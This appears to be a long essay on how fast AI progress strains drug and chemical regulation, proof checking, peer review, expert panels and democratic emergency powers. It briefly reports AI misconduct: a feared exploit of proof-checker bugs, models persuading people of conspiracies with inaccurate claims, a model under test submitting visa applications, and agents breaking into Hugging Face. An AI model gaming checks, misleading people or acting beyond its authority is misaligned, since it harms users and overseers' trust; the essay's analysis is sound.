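Inventions outside medicine also face long waits. In May 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was past the legal deadline on its reviews of more than 500 new chemicals. Early that year, more than 800,000 US patent applications were awaiting a first examination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to certify NuScale's small reactor design. An inventor can usually sell a product while its patent is pending, but a company can't start making a new chemical until the EPA has ruled on it.

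Some testing can speed up along with invention. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes a project with its partner Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. A separate program checks each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years.

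A proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. For example, one set of proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure. Still, software has exact rules that a checker can apply. Nobody can write down the rules of the human body completely enough to prove a drug safe, so faster drug testing depends on better measurements and more willing patients.

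### Approval in stages

Regulators have options between keeping an invention off the market and letting everyone use it. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company confirms the benefit later. Patients get promising drugs sooner, but some companies have finished the confirming trials years late, and it is difficult to withdraw a drug that people already depend on.

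Utah is testing AI prescribing in stages. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after the AI issues them for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. That last stage lets the AI treat many more people without a matching increase in doctors.

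By the $3/n$ rule, 100 patients without a serious error would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 3%, and 500 with 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for a drug that could kill. Because the stages depend on the number of patients rather than elapsed time, a popular service could also reach its 500th patient in weeks, before slow harms appeared. Riskier treatments would therefore also need a minimum period of observation.

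## Can experts and the public still tell what is true?

Regulators depend on evidence that other people have judged. Judging evidence means checking that a result is correct, understanding why it holds, and agreeing on what follows. Experts used to have to follow a proof to check it, so they came to understand the result as they checked it. In 2026, AI proved a series of famous mathematical conjectures, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed some of the proofs before anyone understood them.

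| Result | Announced in 2026 | Form | Did a computer check it? | Did experts understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | Paper and Lean code | Yes | Hardly at all at first |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | 6 November | Paper and Lean code | Yes | Yes, within weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean code | Yes, within a day | Not by the end of November |
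| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | Five-page paper and formal version | Yes | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument |

### How a computer checks a proof

Someone using Lean writes definitions, a theorem and its proof as computer code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems. Writing such code by hand is slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

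The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Checking a major proof usually takes months (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), but volunteers checked this one in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the steps. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had already vetted. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

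Using several checkers matters because any one may have bugs. AI became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI try this without being asked to. Breitner had just built a checker with a proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem, and this checker also accepted the Riemann proof.

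No checker can tell whether a theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers above zero:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \geq 3$$

Lean counts zero as a natural number, so this statement is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. That mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove than intended would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof even though it didn't prove the intended theorem.

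Reading the statement can be a big job. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Sometimes the code does not include the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and this is true of about 38 of those 290. OpenAI never claimed that the code included the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

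### Correct but not understood

Alpöge released no readable paper with the Riemann proof. He first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then called that a joke and said it was about 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need about 16 years to finish 60,000 pages.

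Even so, the proof is useful. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form, which Alpöge also proved, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. For example, a method for testing whether a number is prime, published by Gary Miller in 1976, was guaranteed to give the right answer only if the generalised hypothesis was true. People can now rely on that method without understanding the new proof.

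If P and NP differ, as most experts assume, the Unique Games Conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods on many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked an OpenAI model to state two key claims clearly, and it pieced them together from all over the paper. AI may therefore help experts understand results sooner, although it may also cause the delay in understanding them.

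AI proofs need not be long. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero subspace, into itself. Claude answered no with a five-page counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

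### How experts caught up with one proof

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is the best example so far of experts catching up. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. If a quantum computer looks $T$ times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the bits of the data. The conjecture is that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. If so, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. For most inputs, the number of bits it must read grows no faster than a fixed power of $T$.

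The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that it found a proof on the third day of a run with an unreleased Anthropic model. Four researchers who had proved a special case that August read it, sent comments and began a shorter account for other experts, which was public two days after the announcement. It helped that they knew the problem well and that the proof built on published ideas. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but trusted it because the proof checker Lean had accepted it and other experts had understood it.

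People still disagreed about what the theorem implied. It excludes only one type of quantum speed-up, which most experts already doubted. It does not affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which threatens much of today's encryption. Yet a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. An official who believed the post might have stopped preparing for the threat to encryption, even though the theorem was correct.

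Expert attention may be the scarcest resource. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the Riemann proof already felt like "last week's news" five days later, after further major results. Four specialists could take on one proof about quantum computing, but there are not enough free specialists to assign four to each of several hundred proofs.

### Does it matter whether anyone understands?

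In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026), that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because solving one usually required new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. The medallists fear that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate those ideas or credit earlier work, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the value of problems as a source of new ideas.

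Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the meaning of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully. This is a fair point about individuals, but mathematicians as a group could divide up that proof and teach its parts, which nobody has yet done with the Riemann proof.

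The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be intelligible to people to count as one. That seems too strict, since an unreadable proof that passes every check still justifies relying on the theorem. The medallists' argument is better, because understanding helps people see where a result stops applying and which question to ask next. If AI came to do both, human understanding would matter less for progress, but people would still need it to supervise the AI.

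### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematics is an easy case. A biologist cannot run a kernel over a claim about tumours, so someone has to repeat the experiment.

Repeating experiments is slow. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes an eight-year project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. The typical effect was 85% smaller than the original. Missing details about methods and uncooperative authors caused some of the delay. AI could help by recording methods properly, but cells would still need time to grow.

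AI can write papers much faster than laboratories can test their claims. arXiv, the website where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the number in September 2024. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap and says moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

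Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the cap, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. It was unlikely to cut the total much, because few researchers write more than two papers a month and co-authors can take turns submitting. It also applies to a prolific author's third paper regardless of quality.

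Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge papers for journals and conferences, were already stretched. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that they spent more than 100 million hours on reviews in 2020. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of papers published each year grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, much faster than the number of scientists.

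Some reviewers have let AI write their reviews. In November 2025 the journal Nature reported that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21% of about 76,000 reviews for a leading machine-learning conference. AI reviews may be no worse than human ones, which are inconsistent. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another such conference, two committees judged the same papers separately, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. But if the same few models write both the papers and the reviews, they may miss the same errors, and their reviews would then add little.

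### Could expert panels keep up?

Governments often rely on panels that read a whole field and report what most experts accept. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For its 2021 report on climate science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 studies and answered about 78,000 comments. They considered only studies that journals had accepted by the end of January, and the report came out in August. If research had been moving ten times faster, those six months would have produced roughly as many new findings as five years did at the actual pace.

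Medical reviews give a rough idea of how quickly such conclusions age. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) found that half of the 100 reviews it followed needed updating within 5.5 years. If research moved ten times faster, half would need updating in less than seven months. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that a systematic review takes about 67 weeks to produce, so a typical one would be out of date before it appeared.

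The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has already had this problem. They finished the first edition on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced a model, o3, that did much better on several difficult reasoning tests, and Bengio had to add a note before the report came out in January. Later that year, the group began publishing short updates between its full reports.

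This is probably the right direction. A standing panel could keep a short list of conclusions that governments use, revise each one when important evidence arrives, and record the date of the latest study considered. The World Health Organization did something like this during the Covid pandemic, revising its treatment guidelines as trial results came in. AI could search new papers and flag those that might change a conclusion, so that the experts would argue over a few dozen papers instead of thousands.

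However, part of the IPCC's authority comes from its slow approval process. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown it later. A panel that changed its mind every month would have no time for that, and might look unreliable even when each change was justified. It could keep the slow process for broad conclusions, such as whether a danger is real, and let a smaller group update the numbers. It would also need to say in advance what evidence would change its mind, so that a revision did not look like a response to pressure.

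### Persuaded of falsehoods

Most people never read a panel's report, but more than a billion now use AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gave an early reason for optimism. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the challenged theories fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

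The AI succeeded largely by answering each person's own evidence, which few human debunkers have time to do. But most participants still believed their theory after the 20% drop, and the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the truth.

The same persuasive skill can also promote false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers removed the model's safeguards, it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version gave similar results. But a later conversation correcting the falsehoods reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

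Political persuasion shows a related trade-off. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation in which the AI tried to change their minds. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had much less effect than including many facts.

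The researchers also used AI to check more than 466,000 claims from these conversations. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. A model pushed to make many factual claims may run out of accurate ones and start inventing others, so this does not mean that lies persuade better than truths.

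These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary life. Participants were paid to finish the conversation, while a real voter can stop at any time. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools. But the models are more than a year old, so newer ones may be more persuasive, more accurate, or both.

### Refusing to believe what is true

The opposite failure is to stop listening to arguments, which can be a reasonable response to persuasive AI. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If people can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, hearing a convincing case should raise that probability to about 86%. If AI can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones, hearing one should raise it only to about 53%. A sensible listener would then mostly ignore arguments, including those for important new discoveries.

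Experiments have found milder versions of this. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, even when it was true, but labelling it false had about three times the effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks and other common remedies on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The remedies made people more doubtful of both false and true claims.

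AI fact-checking can lead people to doubt true news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) had an early version of ChatGPT judge news headlines. It identified 90% of the false ones, but people who saw its verdicts were no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, they believed the headline less.

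Experts resist new ideas as well. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active. Afterwards, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more in their fields, and some of that work became highly cited. These researchers had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Few scientists would retire during a compressed century, so established ones would hold their positions through far more changes of theory.

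The evidence is stronger for persuasion than for refusal, because researchers can measure a changed mind after one conversation, while general distrust may build up over years. None of these experiments tested people in a decade when many surprising claims were true. Judging by the arithmetic, better arguments would probably not help much then. Listeners would need evidence that is harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, such as a successful public prediction, a replication by a rival laboratory, or a proof that anyone with a large enough computer can check.

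## Can democracies decide in time without emergency rule?

Even when people agree on the facts, democracies usually take years to pass an important law. Some of that time is wasted, but the rest lets lawmakers gather information, gives opponents a chance to organise, and makes the losers more willing to accept the result.

A few extra weeks gave opponents time to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of about a thousand pages that included a clause stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. State officials from both parties campaigned against it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If both chambers had voted in the same week, the ban might have become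 law before most of its opponents had read it.

An authority is legitimate when people accept its right to decide, including those who lose by the decision. Legitimacy can come from participation, when people or their representatives took part in the decision; from fair procedure, when officials heard both sides and applied the same rules to everyone; or from good outcomes. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts. Their view of these authorities depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was than on whether the result favoured them.

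Rushing a decision harms public participation most, because people need time to hear about a proposal and form a view. A fair procedure can be quick. For example, a judge can hear both sides in an afternoon. Governments cannot rely on good outcomes to justify fast decisions, because outcomes take years to judge and few people credit a government for preventing a disaster.

American governors relied heavily on outcomes during the Covid pandemic, when all fifty used sweeping emergency powers. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss, 2021) argues that people may have resisted the rules partly because state laws let governors make them almost alone. Many state legislatures later cut those powers back, which *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) calls a shortsighted overcorrection. Party loyalty and dislike of the rules themselves surely mattered too, but governors who acted alone in 2020 left some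 of their successors with less power in the next emergency.

### How long rules take

The European Union's AI Act shows how long democratic lawmaking can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

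| Process | Time taken | Ordinary change in that time, if technology moved ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | 6.6 years | 66 years |
| US federal rules, average of 16 cases | About 4 years | 40 years |
| US workplace safety standards, average of 58 | More than 7 years | More than 70 years |
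| Citizens' assembly, from first to last meeting | 47 weeks | 9 years |

The American figures come from 2009 and 2012 reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The 16 rules varied widely, taking from one year to nearly 14. The last row is an average from a 2020 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot study a question and make recommendations. Members typically met for about 19 days in those 47 weeks, so organisers could fit the same work into a month if members could take time off work. Smaller citizens' juries took about five weeks.

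The AI Act's slowness had one clear benefit. The 2021 proposal had no rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Lawmakers were still negotiating then, so they added some. In a compressed century, though, another equally important invention might have arrived before they finished.

The parliament was only one cause of delay. The high-risk duties slipped largely because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. The EU took only eight months to turn the proposed postponement into law, and the same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images. The EU can evidently legislate faster when it faces a deadline and the question is narrow.

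American agencies can already make rules faster by skipping public comment when they have "good cause". Between 2003 and 2010, they issued about 35% of major rules without first publishing a proposal. Many of those rules were urgent or uncontroversial, but at that rate the shortcut is not much of an exception.

### Does acceleration favour executives?

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman gives a general reason to expect more shortcuts. He argues that the separation of powers rests on old assumptions about time. Legislatures were supposed to deliberate slowly and write lasting general rules, courts would apply those rules to past events, and executives would deal with whatever came up. In 1788, Alexander Hamilton had favored a single president because one person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch".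 Scheuerman argues that when society changes quickly, general rules soon go out of date, so legislatures pass vague laws and let the executive fill in the details.

In *Social Acceleration* (2013), the sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that as societies become more complex and divided, they take longer to reach decisions that most people can accept, while faster change leaves them less time to do so. Politicians then hand decisions to whoever can make them sooner, which may be a ministry, a court or companies in the market.

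Recent AI policy partly fits this account. In September 2026 the heads of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the president and the companies set the terms.

Speed does not fully explain why power has shifted to executives. After the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to act against those laws, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Congress had decided in time, but the president wanted a different answer. Wars, welfare states and party deadlock have also strengthened executives over the past century, so it is hard to say how much of the shift Scheuerman and Rosa describe comes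 from acceleration.

### Emergency powers and their safeguards

Emergency powers temporarily let a government do what the law normally forbids or reserves for the legislature, such as suspending rights or ruling by decree. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for them. The classic safeguards go back to the Roman Republic, where the consuls named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, for at most six months. Modern constitutions often require someone other than the head of government to declare or approve the emergency. They also make the powers expire and let courts review how officials use them.

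Expiry dates don't reliably end emergency powers. An American president must renew a national emergency every year, but the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. Just before it ended, almost two years later, parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

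Governments can also avoid the safeguards by not declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that during the pandemic, governments with strong powers to issue decrees used them instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president declared no state of emergency but issued some 50 emergency decrees. Serbia did declare one, which its constitution required parliament to confirm. The government then argued that its own ban on gatherings of more than 100 people prevented parliament from meeting.

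### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their data on erosion came from V-Dem, a project in which more than 3,000 experts rate the condition of democracy in each country. They described their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They counted 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown and accounted for other influences such as wealth and inequality. One of their examples was Turkey, where the government used emergency powers after a failed coup in 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

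The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance in a year of emergency would be 3.5%. The estimate is sensitive to the method, and an earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59%. There are only 54 declines to study, so a few difficult cases can change the result noticeably.

Bjørnskov and Voigt scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on the powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. Governments declared emergencies more often where the constitution made this easier. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. The comparison covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and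 2011.

The result counts against the claim that sweeping emergency powers save many lives, but it does not show that the powers killed people. If using them had caused the deaths, the death toll should have depended on whether the government had declared an emergency, and it did not clearly do so. Countries that write such powers into their constitutions may simply have worse governments.

Similar doubts apply to the link between emergencies and democratic decline. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. Economic crises can also weaken democracy on their own. A leader who already plans to escape constitutional limits may declare an emergency as part of that plan. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison of emergencies to a fever allows for this, since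 a fever is a symptom that may also worsen the illness. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks harm democracy more by building up the security services and encouraging a hostile style of politics than through emergency powers.

The pandemic was a better test because it reached almost every country at about the same time, whatever their leaders wanted. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. *Global democratic trends before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that 43% of democracies took measures that were disproportionate, illegal, indefinite or unnecessary. So did 90% of countries that were already undemocratic. More than two-thirds of the democracies that took such measures had been weak or in decline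 before the pandemic.

Much of the damage to democracy was temporary. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues tracked 144 countries and found that violations of democratic standards mostly came early and then declined. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that the number of countries with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later. Courts and parliaments in many democracies forced executives to weaken or withdraw measures, including some that were useful against the virus.

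Emergency powers seem to speed up a democratic decline that has already begun and do less harm where courts and legislatures are strong. This is only partly reassuring about a compressed century, because the pandemic's worst phase lasted about two years and people expected it to end.

### An emergency with no end date

Rapid AI progress may not have the recognisable beginning and end that floods and wars usually have. Chan and colleagues want companies to report measures that could reveal the onset of an intelligence explosion, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains. Those figures would help, but they rise gradually, and no particular level marks the start of an emergency. The end is even harder to define, because the technology does not go away.

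Suppose a legislature grants special powers over AI for 90 days at a time. Over a decade it would vote on them about 40 times, and the votes could easily become routine, so the powers could last far too long. But if change came ten times faster than it does now, each 90-day period would bring two and a half years of change at today's pace, and each version of the powers could be out of date before the next vote.

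South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. An emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60% of the members. This works well when the danger is expected to shrink. If a danger from AI were growing, 41% of the members could block a later extension and end the controls when people needed them most.

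One emergency can also follow another. Hungary's government declared an emergency over migration, then another over the pandemic, and a third in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. In a decade of constant invention, a government that wanted to keep its emergency powers would almost always have a new reason to do so, and some leaders could use those powers to entrench themselves permanently.

Attaching the time limit to a specific measure would be safer. An order to suspend one named AI system could lapse after 30 days unless the legislature confirmed it, and nobody would have to decide whether the country was in a state of emergency. Laws drafted in advance could specify who may issue such orders and on what evidence.

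### Executive power over AI in 2025 and 2026

The United States has already used executive power in this way, with fewer limits. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew the models from all users. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* puts it, a secret letter sent without warning had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judges the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

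The department did not need to declare an emergency because it relied on permanent export control law. Lawyers dispute whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual public comment and from most ordinary court challenges. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not have to. One department could therefore act without the approval, public notice or full court review that normally restrain emergency powers, although the controls proved temporary.

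The order also changed what the government meant by "voluntary". An executive order earlier that June had stated that it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after the Anthropic order, companies could hardly refuse the government's voluntary reviews. The framework for those reviews was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

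In October the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). It first told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their AI immediately, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this account to a State Department spokesman. The Information reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the task force, threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate.

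Presidents of both parties have also stretched older powers. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the law has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

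Some of these measures may have been sensible, since a government that learns of a dangerous model should not have to wait for a four-year rulemaking. But Congress could have openly given an agency the power to act quickly, with a time limit and a right of appeal, at any point since the danger became clear.

### Does speed require executive rule?

The case for executive rule during rapid AI progress runs roughly as follows:

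1. Some dangers from AI will require a binding decision within days.
2. Legislatures cannot decide that quickly.
3. Executives can, and their decisions will usually be better than delay.
4. No arrangement that keeps the other branches involved would be fast enough.
5. Executives must therefore be free to govern alone while AI progress remains rapid.

Some decisions could not wait, but that does not justify executive rule over all the others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, hours mattered. Democracies would still have months or years to decide many of the largest questions, such as who may own resources in space or whether AIs can vote, even in a compressed century.

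Legislatures can act within days. Several passed major laws in under two weeks during the financial crisis of 2008 and at the start of the pandemic in 2020.

| Law | Days from publication to final vote | Checks in the law |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, October 2008 | 13 | Money in instalments, a special inspector general and a congressional panel |
| German bank rescue, October 2008 | 4 | New aid to end in 2009, and a parliamentary committee to monitor it |
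| Danish epidemic law, March 2020 | Less than 1 | Expiry after about a year |
| UK Coronavirus Act, March 2020 | 6 | Expiry after two years, with a vote every six months |
| US pandemic relief, March 2020 | 8 | A special inspector general and a congressional commission |

The American bank rescue shows that even a short debate can add safeguards to an emergency law. The Treasury's three-page first draft would have provided $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell by about 7% that day. The delay did harm, but by the time the House passed a revised bill four days later, Congress had added the checks in the table and removed the most dangerous clause by allowing some court review.

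These laws are imperfect counterexamples because most of them gave ministers money or broad powers and left the difficult choices for later. The US Treasury, for example, asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets but soon used much of it to buy shares in banks. Lawmakers also understood banks and epidemics better than they would understand a new kind of AI.

A legislature can't work at that speed all the time, either. Suppose a compressed century brought 100 major inventions a year and one in ten needed an urgent law. At two weeks each, those ten laws would take 20 weeks of the year. If half the inventions needed one, the laws would take 100 weeks. Legislatures can handle occasional emergencies, but a continuous stream would force them to delegate, unless AI could safely take over some of the preparation.

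Executives have a mixed record on speed. Comparing rich countries in a 2020 PNAS paper, Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies were slower to adopt Covid restrictions, which supports the case for concentrated power. But *Executive overreach and underreach in the pandemic* points out that while some leaders grabbed too much power, others did almost nothing. A president who doubts the danger, or whose donors profit from it, can be slower than a parliament, and executive rule leaves nobody else to act. The Anthropic order was fast, but it also cut off millions of people it was not aimed at.

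The weakest step in the case for emergency rule is the claim that other branches must stay out. The legal theorist Carl Schmitt argued in the 1920s that law cannot bind whoever decides on a state of emergency. Ginsburg and Versteeg tested this idea in *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments constrained executives in many countries during the pandemic. They think several institutions together are more likely than an executive alone to produce measures that suit local conditions and end on time. They concede that a pandemic is a special case, because the necessary information is spread across the country. Knowledge about a dangerous AI model may be confined to one company and a few officials, which makes outside checks harder but unchecked errors more likely.

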